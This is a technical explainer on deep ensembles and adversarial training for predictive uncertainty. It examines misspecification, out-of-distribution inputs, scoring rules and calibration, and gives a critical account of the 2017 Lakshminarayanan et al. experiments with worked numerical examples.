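# Deep ensembles and adversarial training under misspecified models and out-of-distribution inputs

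## What deep ensembles, adversarial training, misspecification and out-of-distribution inputs are

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one design and one training set but start from different random weights. Its prediction is the average of the probabilities they output. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) of DeepMind proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easy way to get trustworthy probabilities from neural networks. They added adversarial training, in which each network also learns from inputs altered to raise its error. In the 2017 conference version, which made the method standard, they offered the combination "for robustness to model misspecification and out-of-distribution examples".

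That phrase covers several different failures, and a method can help with one of them while doing nothing about another.

### From one network to an average of several

A classifier network computes one number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For example, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability is the network's confidence. When the target was a quantity instead of a class, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had the network output the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution.

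To build the ensemble they trained M such networks, its members, usually five. Every member saw the whole training set. Different starting weights and a different order of examples were enough to make the members differ, and the older trick of giving each member a random resample would have left it with only about 63% of the distinct data points. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x),$$

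where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of member m. If one member gives a cat 0.9 and a dog 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the ensemble gives 0.5 to each. If both had given 0.9 and 0.1, averaging would have changed nothing. Averaging can only alter a prediction where the members differ, so any benefit it brings has to come from there.

In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, with some reservations about the resources they require. They describe the method as training networks separately and averaging their predictions, and leave out adversarial training, which was originally part of it.

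### Adversarial examples and training on them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly in a direction that raises the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap way to make one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)).$$

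The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives how the loss changes as each input coordinate increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every coordinate by the same small amount $\epsilon$.

Suppose a model with two features computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and passes it through a logistic function to get the probability of class 1. For the input (0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67. If class 1 is correct, the loss rises when $x_1$ falls and when $x_2$ rises, so the signs of its gradient are −1 and +1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adversarial example is (0.4, 0.4), which lowers the score to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the probability would be 0.49, and the model would pick the wrong class.

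The score fell by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3. An image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so that sum can be large, and a small change to each pixel can then change the score a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

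Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with the labels of the original inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original and the loss on the altered copy, and recomputed the copies as the network changed. This reduced one kind of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of ±$\epsilon$ per pixel instead gave an error rate of 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change. When the adversarially trained network still misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was 81.4%.

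Lakshminarayanan and colleagues said they aimed to use adversarial training to smooth the predicted probabilities around each training point. They set $\epsilon$ to 1% of the range of each input feature, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used 25% on digits. Copying a training point's label to its perturbed version assumes that inputs close to the data keep the same label. The objective does not reward lower confidence on inputs that resemble no training example, so any improvement on those inputs would be a side effect.

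### The failures that "robustness" runs together

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, give the standard definition of misspecification. Let H be the set of distributions a model can represent as its weights vary. The model is misspecified when the true distribution lies outside H.

A model can be misspecified because its noise model is wrong. Kato and colleagues give the example of a road that splits in two. Suppose half the drivers in the data steer to −1 and half to +1. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most probable action is to drive straight on between the lanes. More data does not help, because no Gaussian can have two peaks. An ensemble should not help much either, because with enough data every member learns roughly the same wrong distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recognized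 that a Gaussian could be too restrictive and suggested a mixture of Gaussians as an alternative. In their regression experiments, however, they replaced the averaged mixture of the members' Gaussians with a single Gaussian. Classification mostly avoids this problem because K probabilities can express any distribution over K classes.

A function class can also be too small. For example, the least-squares line for the curve $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is $y = x - 1/6$, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. Five separately trained lines would be identical, so the ensemble would equal any one of its members.

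Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, but the members of an ensemble can still share an error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that this can happen because limited data and regularisation (penalties that keep the fitted function simple) pull every training run the same way. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly at one end, where there is almost no noise. The members all smoothed over the oscillation, so their disagreement stayed low where they were systematically wrong, and the noise level they predicted there was too high because it included the misfit. The result looks like misspecification even though the networks could in principle have represented the true function, and it occurred inside the range of the training data.

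The remaining failures concern the inputs, and Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distinguish two of them in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Under distribution shift, the test inputs come from a different distribution but the labels still apply, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. Predictions can still be right or wrong, and ideally confidence falls as accuracy does. In the other case, the input belongs to none of the known classes, such as a letter of the alphabet given to a network trained on digits. The softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the ten digits, all of which are wrong, so the best possible output is a nearly even split. "Out-of-distribution (OOD) input" covers any input from outside the training distribution, but in many experiments the term refers only to inputs from unknown classes.

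The 2016 workshop draft by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treated misspecification and out-of-distribution inputs as one thing. It referred to "unknown unknowns or model misspecification" and gave a new class at test time as the example. This is fair in one sense, since a ten-class model cannot represent an eleventh class. But the same model may predict exactly the right probabilities for every input from the training distribution, whereas the Gaussian in the split-road example does not fit even its own training data.

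Distribution shift can also turn a misspecified model's tolerable error into a large one. The straight line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4, and five identical lines would show no disagreement there. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the model class is correct, ordinary training on the original data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, even though the test inputs have shifted. Reweighting the training data to resemble the test data becomes useful when the model is misspecified.

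The best error any method can achieve may still be large, because the error bound in that paper depends on how much the training inputs reveal about the parameters that matter at the test inputs. For example, a flexible class that contains $x^2$ also contains functions that match it between 0 and 1 but take any value at 2, and these all fit data from that range equally well. So a model can fail on out-of-distribution inputs even when its class is correct, and a misspecified model can also fail on inputs like those it was trained on.

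Concept shift, a change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes, fits neither of Ovadia and colleagues' cases. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained an ensemble of three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. The error in the predicted position rose to 2.8 times its previous value, while disagreement among the networks fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The new friction showed only in how the block had responded to earlier pushes, and the networks made little use of that information, so the change did not make their predictions diverge.

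### Scores for predictions

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.8, the NLL is 0.22; if it gave 0.01, the NLL is 4.6. Lower is better, and a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the first class correct, it is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Some authors, including Lakshminarayanan et al. and Ovadia et al., divide by the number of classes, which gives 0.047 here, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

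Both are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is best when the prediction equals the true distribution. This also makes NLL a sensible training loss. The adversarial term in the 2016 recipe lacks this guarantee because it scores a prediction at one input against a label observed at another. The claim that it improves probabilities rests on experiments.

Calibration is a narrower property. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 are correct, and another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the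 ECE is 0.05. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If ten digits are equally common, a model that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image has an ECE of zero, even though it does not distinguish between digits.

None of these scores applies to an input of an unknown class, which has no correct label. The usual test for such inputs is detection, which checks whether OOD inputs get higher uncertainty scores than normal ones. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input has a higher score than a random normal one. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The simplest detector, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), treats low confidence as a sign that an input is OOD.

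Another score is the disagreement among an ensemble's members, which can be measured by the variance of their probabilities or by mutual information. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. In the cat-and-dog case, the average of 0.5 and 0.5 has entropy 0.69 and each member has entropy 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. The variance of the cat probability is 0.16. Two members that both output 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same average with zero disagreement. That would suggest that the picture is ambiguous, whereas the disagreement in the cat-and-dog case suggests that the networks have not learned what this input is.

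A score that detects OOD inputs well may still fail to identify the model's mistakes. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the ideal OOD detector depends only on how likely an input is under the in-distribution and OOD distributions, whatever the model predicts for it. They compared fourteen methods on data with repeated human labels, which let them estimate how far each prediction was from the best possible one. Some methods ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another.

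### Three comparisons

The most common test compares an ensemble with one of its own members. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, the NLL of the averaged probabilities can never exceed the members' average NLL on any labelled input, shifted or not. If the cat-and-dog picture shows a cat, the members' NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, and the ensemble's is 0.69. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative. ECE has no such guarantee. Averaging can lower confidence below the members' mean but never raise it above, which helps if the members are overconfident but can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident.

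A harder test compares the ensemble with a single network that uses the same compute or has the same accuracy. Five members take five times as much compute to train and run as one, so Gillis and Trappenberg advise comparing methods at matched compute. If one larger network does as well, the benefit came from size. Temperature scaling can also correct a single network's confidence with little compute, by dividing the softmax inputs by one constant fitted on held-out data.

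The last comparison is between ensembles of the same size trained with and without adversarial examples. It has to use ensembles because a technique that improves one network may add nothing once five are averaged. A fair comparison also includes members trained on random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of the adversarial direction from that of extra, slightly noisy data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran that control on handwritten digits, and adversarial training did better. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial training made little difference.

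## The 2017 experiments with and without adversarial training

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their method on ten regression data sets and three image data sets. Averaging the networks' predictions improved most of the results. Adversarial training clearly improved the results on handwritten digits, but on the other data it had little effect, made the results worse or was not tested.

### The recipe

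The recipe trains an ensemble, usually of five networks, using adversarial training and a loss that is a proper scoring rule. Each training step makes a copy of the current batch, perturbs it with FGSM, and adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the losses on the original and perturbed examples. The networks train independently, so they can train in parallel.

The step size is 1% of each feature's range because a single ε makes little sense for a table in which one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 700. A pixel that is blank in every training image has a range of zero, so the adversarial copies never alter it.

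For classification, the scoring-rule part of the recipe changes nothing, since networks normally train on NLL anyway. For regression it changes a lot. The usual practice is to output one number and minimise its squared error, which gives no estimate of the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimised

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

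plus a constant. Suppose the mean is off by 2. A variance of 1 costs 2.00, a variance of 4 costs 1.19 and a variance of 16 costs 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict how wrong it will be.

The single Gaussian that replaces the members' mixture has the same mean and variance as the mixture:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2) - \mu_*^2.$$

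Two ensemble members with means of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, give a combined mean of 3 and a combined variance of 2. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the combined variance is the average of the members' variances, which is 1 and estimates noise in the data, plus the variance of their means, which is also 1 and reflects disagreement between the members.

One of the paper's conference reviewers asked for a mathematical justification for replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian. A partial justification is that if outcomes followed the mixture, no other single Gaussian would have a lower expected NLL. But the Gaussian's shape can still be badly wrong, as it was for the road that splits in two. If the members' means are 0 and 10, the combined Gaussian peaks at 5. The guarantee that averaging never does worse than the members' average NLL applies only to the mixture.

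### Smoothing as the case for adversarial training

The authors argued that smoothing would ideally raise the probability of the observed label in every direction around a training point. Choosing a plus or a minus for each of D features gives 2^D directions, or about 10^236 for a digit image of 784 pixels, which is too many to train on. A random direction may not raise the loss at all. FGSM picks a direction in which the loss is high, and the authors considered this the best single direction to train on.

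A linear score shows how much the direction of a step matters. If all D weights have the same size w, an FGSM step changes the score by εDw. Random signs mostly cancel, so a typical random step changes it by about ε√D·w, and half the time the change lowers the loss. With 784 pixels, the FGSM step changes the score 28 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that the expected effect of random noise on any linear score is zero.

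This explains why FGSM is an efficient way to smooth a network's predictions, but not why smoothing should improve the predicted probabilities. A network that gives one class a probability of 0.99 throughout a region is perfectly smooth there, but it is overconfident if only 70% of the labels in that region belong to that class.

Besides smoothing predictions, adversarial training pulls the prediction at the shifted input towards the original input's label, even if that label was the unlikely one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrasted it with virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that needs no label. That method finds the small change to the input that alters the prediction most, and penalises abrupt changes in the prediction.

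Goodfellow and colleagues had also warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse when a model is too simple for its data. This is one form of misspecification, and adversarial training would be expected, if anything, to do harm in such cases.

### Why the adversarial loss is not a proper scoring rule

A small example shows how the loss on adversarial copies can favour the wrong probabilities. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the label y, also 1 or −1, equal x with probability 0.9. The model has one weight w and predicts

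$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}.$$

This model can represent the truth exactly. The NLL of one example is log(1 + e^{−ywx}), so the expected loss on the original data is

$$L(w) = 0.9 \log(1 + e^{-w}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{w}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^w = 9, so w = 2.197 and the prediction at x = 1 is 0.900, which is correct.

For a positive w, FGSM replaces x with x − εy. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that for logistic regression, which this is, FGSM finds the true worst case. An example at x = 1 with the common label y = 1 moves inwards to 1 − ε. An example at x = 1 with the rare label y = −1 moves outwards to 1 + ε. The expected loss on the copies is therefore

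$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) = 0.9 \log(1 + e^{-(1-\epsilon)w}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{(1+\epsilon)w}),$$

and its minimum satisfies

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)}{1 + e^{(1-\epsilon)w}} = \frac{0.1\,(1+\epsilon)}{1 + e^{-(1+\epsilon)w}}.$$

For ε = 0.1, the solution is w ≈ 2.17, which predicts 0.897 at x = 1. For ε = 0.5, it is w ≈ 1.63, which predicts 0.836. The model could represent the true answer, but the adversarial loss was lower at a different one.

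The error does not always go towards caution. If y equals x with probability 0.99 instead, the same calculation with ε = 0.5 gives 0.999. When the labels are almost always right, the main effect of the attack is to shrink the useful signal, and the model makes up for this with a larger weight. So adversarial training can make a model underconfident on noisy labels and overconfident on clean ones. The recipe adds the clean loss with equal weight, which reduces the distortion:

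| ε | Truth 0.90, copies only | Truth 0.90, both losses | Truth 0.99, copies only | Truth 0.99, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.836 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The inputs span a range of 2, so the 1% rule gives ε = 0.02, where the distortion is negligible. An ε of 0.5 is a quarter of the range, the same proportion Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits.

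A flexible network could avoid the distortion in this example by predicting 0.9 everywhere within ε of x = 1, so that the attack could not change the prediction. A logistic curve cannot be flat there and still separate the two inputs. But flatness only helps if the true probability is also roughly constant over that distance, which requires ε to be small compared with the distance over which the true probability changes.

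The 2016 draft of the paper described a score that was a weighted combination of a term for the original inputs and a term for the adversarial inputs, and it misstated which weight makes the score proper. The score is guaranteed to be proper only when all the weight is on the original inputs.

A related guarantee, about choosing the right class rather than the right probability, also fails for the log loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) discusses when minimising a worst-case loss also minimises the share of inputs that an attacker can push into the wrong class. For a loss to ensure this for every data distribution, some score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero when both classes are equally likely. No convex loss meets this condition. The log loss is convex, and its expected loss in that case is lowest at a score of zero, where it is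 0.69.

### Regression

The first experiment fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. The paper plots four versions: five networks trained on squared error, one network with a learned variance, the same network with adversarial training, and an ensemble of five networks. It concludes that learning the variance improved the uncertainty estimates and that averaging networks helped, especially far from the data. It draws no conclusion about adversarial training from this plot.

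They then added a small wave to the curve near the origin. Networks trained on squared error roughly followed the wave, while networks with a learned variance modelled it as noise and predicted a wide spread there. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman later described this behaviour, in which the predicted noise absorbs the model's misfit. In such a case, the scoring rule can make the predicted uncertainty match the actual error, but it also lets the network leave the structure unlearned.

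The experiments on the ten real data sets used small networks, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. For most sets, the results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. These are the NLLs for seven of the sets. They can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Data set | Five networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | One network, learned variance and adversarial training | Five networks, learned variance |
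|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Learning the variance gave by far the largest improvement. With five networks trained on squared error, the only measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between their predictions, and this was much too small to reflect the total uncertainty, even on ordinary test data. On a data set of song release years, their 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

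Going from one network to five brought a smaller gain on six of these seven sets. Adversarial training of a single network made almost no difference on most of them. The largest improvement, from 1.61 to 1.51 on Energy, is well within the reported spread of 0.28 to 0.40. The authors concluded that adversarial training did not significantly help on these benchmarks. It did not improve the point predictions either. The typical error rose from 4.64 to 4.75 on Protein and from 8.89 to 9.02 on the song data.

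On Naval propulsion, adversarial training worsened the NLL from −5.65 to −4.08. For a well-calibrated Gaussian, these values correspond to standard deviations of about 0.0009 and 0.004. The 2017 paper gives no reason, but the data suggest one. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), they come from a simulator of a frigate's gas turbine. A model has to infer how far the machinery has decayed from 16 measurements, such as torque and fuel flow. The decay coefficient for the compressor varies only between 0.95 and 1. The ship's speed varies from 3 to 27 knots and probably accounts for most of the range of the measurements. A shift of 1% of that range may therefore be as large as the effect of substantial wear. The adversarial copy would then describe a machine with different wear but keep the old coefficient, and the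 network would have to predict a wider spread to fit both.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left out the results for an ensemble of five adversarially trained networks on these sets because they were "very similar" to those of the ordinary ensemble, with overlapping error bars. That is plausible for most of the sets but hard to reconcile with the Naval results. An ensemble's variance can never be smaller than the average of its members' variances, so averaging cannot correct predictions that are too wide. Averaging could have closed the gap on Naval only if adversarial training had mainly harmed the members' means.

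The omission also means that the paper's main regression results are for ensembles without adversarial training, so they are not evidence for combining the two. Those ensembles compared well with two approximate Bayesian methods, probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a single network at test time and averages the predictions over many passes. On Energy, the ensemble's NLL was 1.38, against 1.99 for dropout and 2.04 for probabilistic backpropagation. On Concrete, dropout and the ensemble were about level, at 3.04 and 3.06.

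### Digits, house numbers and photographs

Adversarial training did best on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 200 units each. Adversarial training lowered the error rate, the NLL and the Brier score at every ensemble size, and adding members to the ensemble lowered them too. Adversarial training also did better than random-sign perturbations of the same size. Results were similar for a network with two hidden layers and for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

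The comparison with random signs provides little evidence about smoothing, because a random step of the same size barely changes the network's output. Part of the gain in NLL probably came from higher accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that adversarial training reduces errors on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% for one of their networks.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training helped a single convolutional network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The authors suggested that adversarial training might not move the boundary between classes much if the classes are well separated, but they were unsure of this.

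On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, they tested only averaging, because adversarial training would have taken too much computation. Averaging worked well:

| Members | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

(The Brier scores here are sums over the classes; the paper divides them by a thousand.) About half of the total improvement came with the second network. There is a simple reason for this pattern. Imagine the average prediction of infinitely many members. Each actual member deviates from it by some random amount, and when M separately trained members are averaged, the expected squared size of the deviation falls to 1/M of its original value. The expected Brier score is therefore

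$$A + \frac{B}{M},$$

where A is the score of the infinite ensemble and B comes from the deviations of individual members. With A = 0.270 and B = 0.047, this formula matches all ten published scores to within 0.001. So about 15% of a single network's Brier score came from its individual deviations, and averaging could remove no more than that. The rest includes errors that all members share and labels that nobody could have predicted.

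This may explain the results on the two digit datasets. If adversarial training mainly makes members deviate less, it lowers B, and its benefit shrinks as members are added, as on SVHN. If it also corrects errors that the members share, it lowers A, and the benefit remains in a large ensemble, as on MNIST. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments did not measure A and B separately.

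Their ensembles also beat Monte Carlo dropout on both digit sets. The comparison used as many networks as dropout passes. Another conference reviewer objected that a dropout pass takes far less computation than training another network, but added that the ensembles still seemed to do better with fewer members.

### Inputs from unknown classes

The experiments tested the out-of-distribution half of the claim by giving trained networks images that belonged to none of the known classes and measuring the entropy of the averaged prediction. With ten classes, this entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for an even split.

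The authors first tested networks trained on digits on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same image format. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose as the ensemble grew, while Monte Carlo dropout still made confident predictions for some letters. The most common entropy value rose faster with adversarial training than without it, and they concluded that adversarial training improves uncertainty on unseen classes. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed most on letters that resembled no digit.

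This is the paper's only direct evidence that adversarial training helps with out-of-distribution inputs, and it consists of histograms for one pair of data sets, without a detection score such as AUROC. The benefit also came from the data set on which adversarial training had improved everything else. The loss does not reward uncertainty about letters, and the 1% rule leaves always-blank pixels unchanged, although a letter may well have ink there. It is therefore unclear why adversarial training helped and whether it would help on other data.

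The authors next trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their method was again more uncertain than dropout, but they drew no separate conclusion about adversarial training. For a larger test, they trained on the dogs in ImageNet and used its other categories as unknown classes. Uncertainty on the unknown classes improved with ensemble size, but they did not try adversarial training in this test.

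An early outside test of the full recipe was less favourable. In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Louizos and Welling (2017) compared several methods on digits and letters using LeNet, a small convolutional network. They trained the ensemble's ten members adversarially with ε = 0.25, far above the 1% rule. Its uncertainty on letters was no better than dropout's, and its error rate on digits was 0.7%, against 0.5% for dropout and 0.6% for a single ordinary network. They also trained a five-member ensemble with ε = 0.1 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. Its uncertainty on the unseen classes was similar to dropout's, but its error rate on the known classes was 21%, against 16% for dropout.

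Louizos and Welling suspected that the method was sensitive to the size of the perturbation, ε, and the number of members. Their results fit that suspicion, since ten averaged networks would normally beat a single one. But they did not test an ensemble without adversarial training, so they could not tell whether the large ε was the cause.

### The reviewers' objections and the word "optional"

The published reviews of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper were generally favourable, but Reviewer 2 was not convinced by adversarial training. The reviewer found the link between smoothness and calibration vague and asked why adversarial training had a significant effect on images but hardly any on regression. After discussion with the other reviewers, Reviewer 2 raised the score but still called adversarial training "the weakest part of the paper".

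A plausible explanation for the regression results is that copied targets are less accurate than copied class labels. A digit keeps its identity when each pixel changes by 1%, so the copied label is almost always right. In a regression problem, the target can change with every small change in the input, so the copied target is slightly wrong. Even a small error can matter when the target is very precise, as on Naval propulsion. This does not explain why the benefit faded on house numbers, which also keep their labels.

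Reviewer 2 also asked whether ordinary data augmentation, such as random cropping, would work as well as adversarial training. Cropped images are realistic, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally but able to expose flaws in the model. If cropping had brought the same gain, perturbing images in the adversarial direction would not have been essential. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that crops and flips were complementary to adversarial training and might improve performance further, but they did not run the comparison.

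The final version of the paper claims somewhat less for adversarial training than an earlier draft did. The draft called ensembles and adversarial training "sufficient to obtain well-calibrated uncertainty estimates", and its algorithm included the adversarial step without qualification. The final version marks that step "optional" and says adversarial training is "not strictly necessary in all cases". It keeps the sentence that offers the combination of ensembles and adversarial training for robustness to misspecification and out-of-distribution examples.

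For a while, other researchers treated adversarial training as part of the method. Louizos and Welling left deep ensembles out of their test on adversarial examples because the ensembles had trained on such examples, and *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) excluded them from a similar test for the same reason. *NOMU* (2021), which proposes another way to estimate uncertainty, omits adversarial training on the grounds that its effectiveness falls quickly as the ensemble grows. In the 2017 experiments, that was true for the house numbers but not for the handwritten digits, where adversarial training helped at every ensemble size. The large image benchmarks that established the reputation of deep ensembles also omitted it, so their results are evidence about averaging alone.

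## When no model in the class is correct

The 2017 paper's claim about misspecification rests more on an argument than on its experiments. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, is a way to find the single best model in a class. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful one, so it should do better when the truth lies outside the class. They took this argument from Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002) and Clarke's *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (2003). The argument is much weaker for deep ensembles, because their members all minimise the same loss on the same data, whereas the models in those two papers' examples differ by design.

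### Selecting one model and combining several

Bayesian model averaging starts with a list of models and a prior probability for each. Given data D, the weight of model k is

$$P(M_k \mid D) \propto P(M_k)\, P(D \mid M_k),$$

and the prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. If one model's average NLL is lower than another's by 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, for every thousand data points.

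Bayesian model averaging concentrates its weights on the correct model when that model is on the list, and *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) notes that the resulting average is optimal in an information-theoretic sense. If the correct model is missing, the weights still concentrate, but on the model closest to the truth. Minka called the method "soft model selection" because the weights represent uncertainty about which single model generated all the data, and that uncertainty disappears as data accumulate.

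Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is also a model, which labels the points inside it "o". An equal-weight vote among the three models is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging moves its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%, so its accuracy falls. Minka's remedy was to apply Bayesian inference to combinations of the models, which include the equal-weight vote.

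Clarke compared Bayesian averaging with stacking, which chooses the weights by how well the combined prediction does on held-out data. His list had three linear regression models. One used variables 1 to 3, another 4 to 6 and the last 7 to 9. He generated 100 data points from a true model that used various sets of variables, and measured the expected squared distance between the true coefficients and the estimated ones:

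| Variables in the true model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Most probable single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian averaging did better than stacking when the true model was among those listed, but worse when the truth mixed variables from several listed models, because a combination could then come closer to the truth than any one model. In the last row, two of the four true variables appear in no listed model and the other two appear in the same one, so there was nothing useful to combine and stacking did slightly worse.

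### An example with two peaks

Suppose the outcomes come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), and the model class contains only single Gaussians N(m, 1). The true distribution has mean 0 and variance 5, so the expected NLL of a model is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + m^2).$$

| Prediction | Expected NLL |
|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the best single model | 3.42 |
| N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1) alone | 5.42 |
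| Equal average of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) | 2.05 |
| N(0, 5), one Gaussian with a learned variance | 2.22 |

The average of the two outer models is the true distribution, so no prediction has a lower expected NLL. At any point, the average is at least half as dense as the Gaussian that produced the point, so its NLL is at most log 2 = 0.69 higher than that Gaussian's. Knowing which Gaussian produced each point would give an expected NLL of 1.42, so the average's expected NLL is at most 2.11.

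The two wrong models combine into a correct one, but each alone is much worse than N(0, 1), and nothing in ordinary training leads to them. The example therefore supports the 2017 argument less than it seems to.

Bayesian averaging does not find them. With 100 data points whose mean is 0 and a flat prior, the posterior for m is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. Averaging over this posterior gives the predictive distribution N(0, 1.01), which has an NLL of 3.40. With 10,000 points, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the NLL is back to 3.42.

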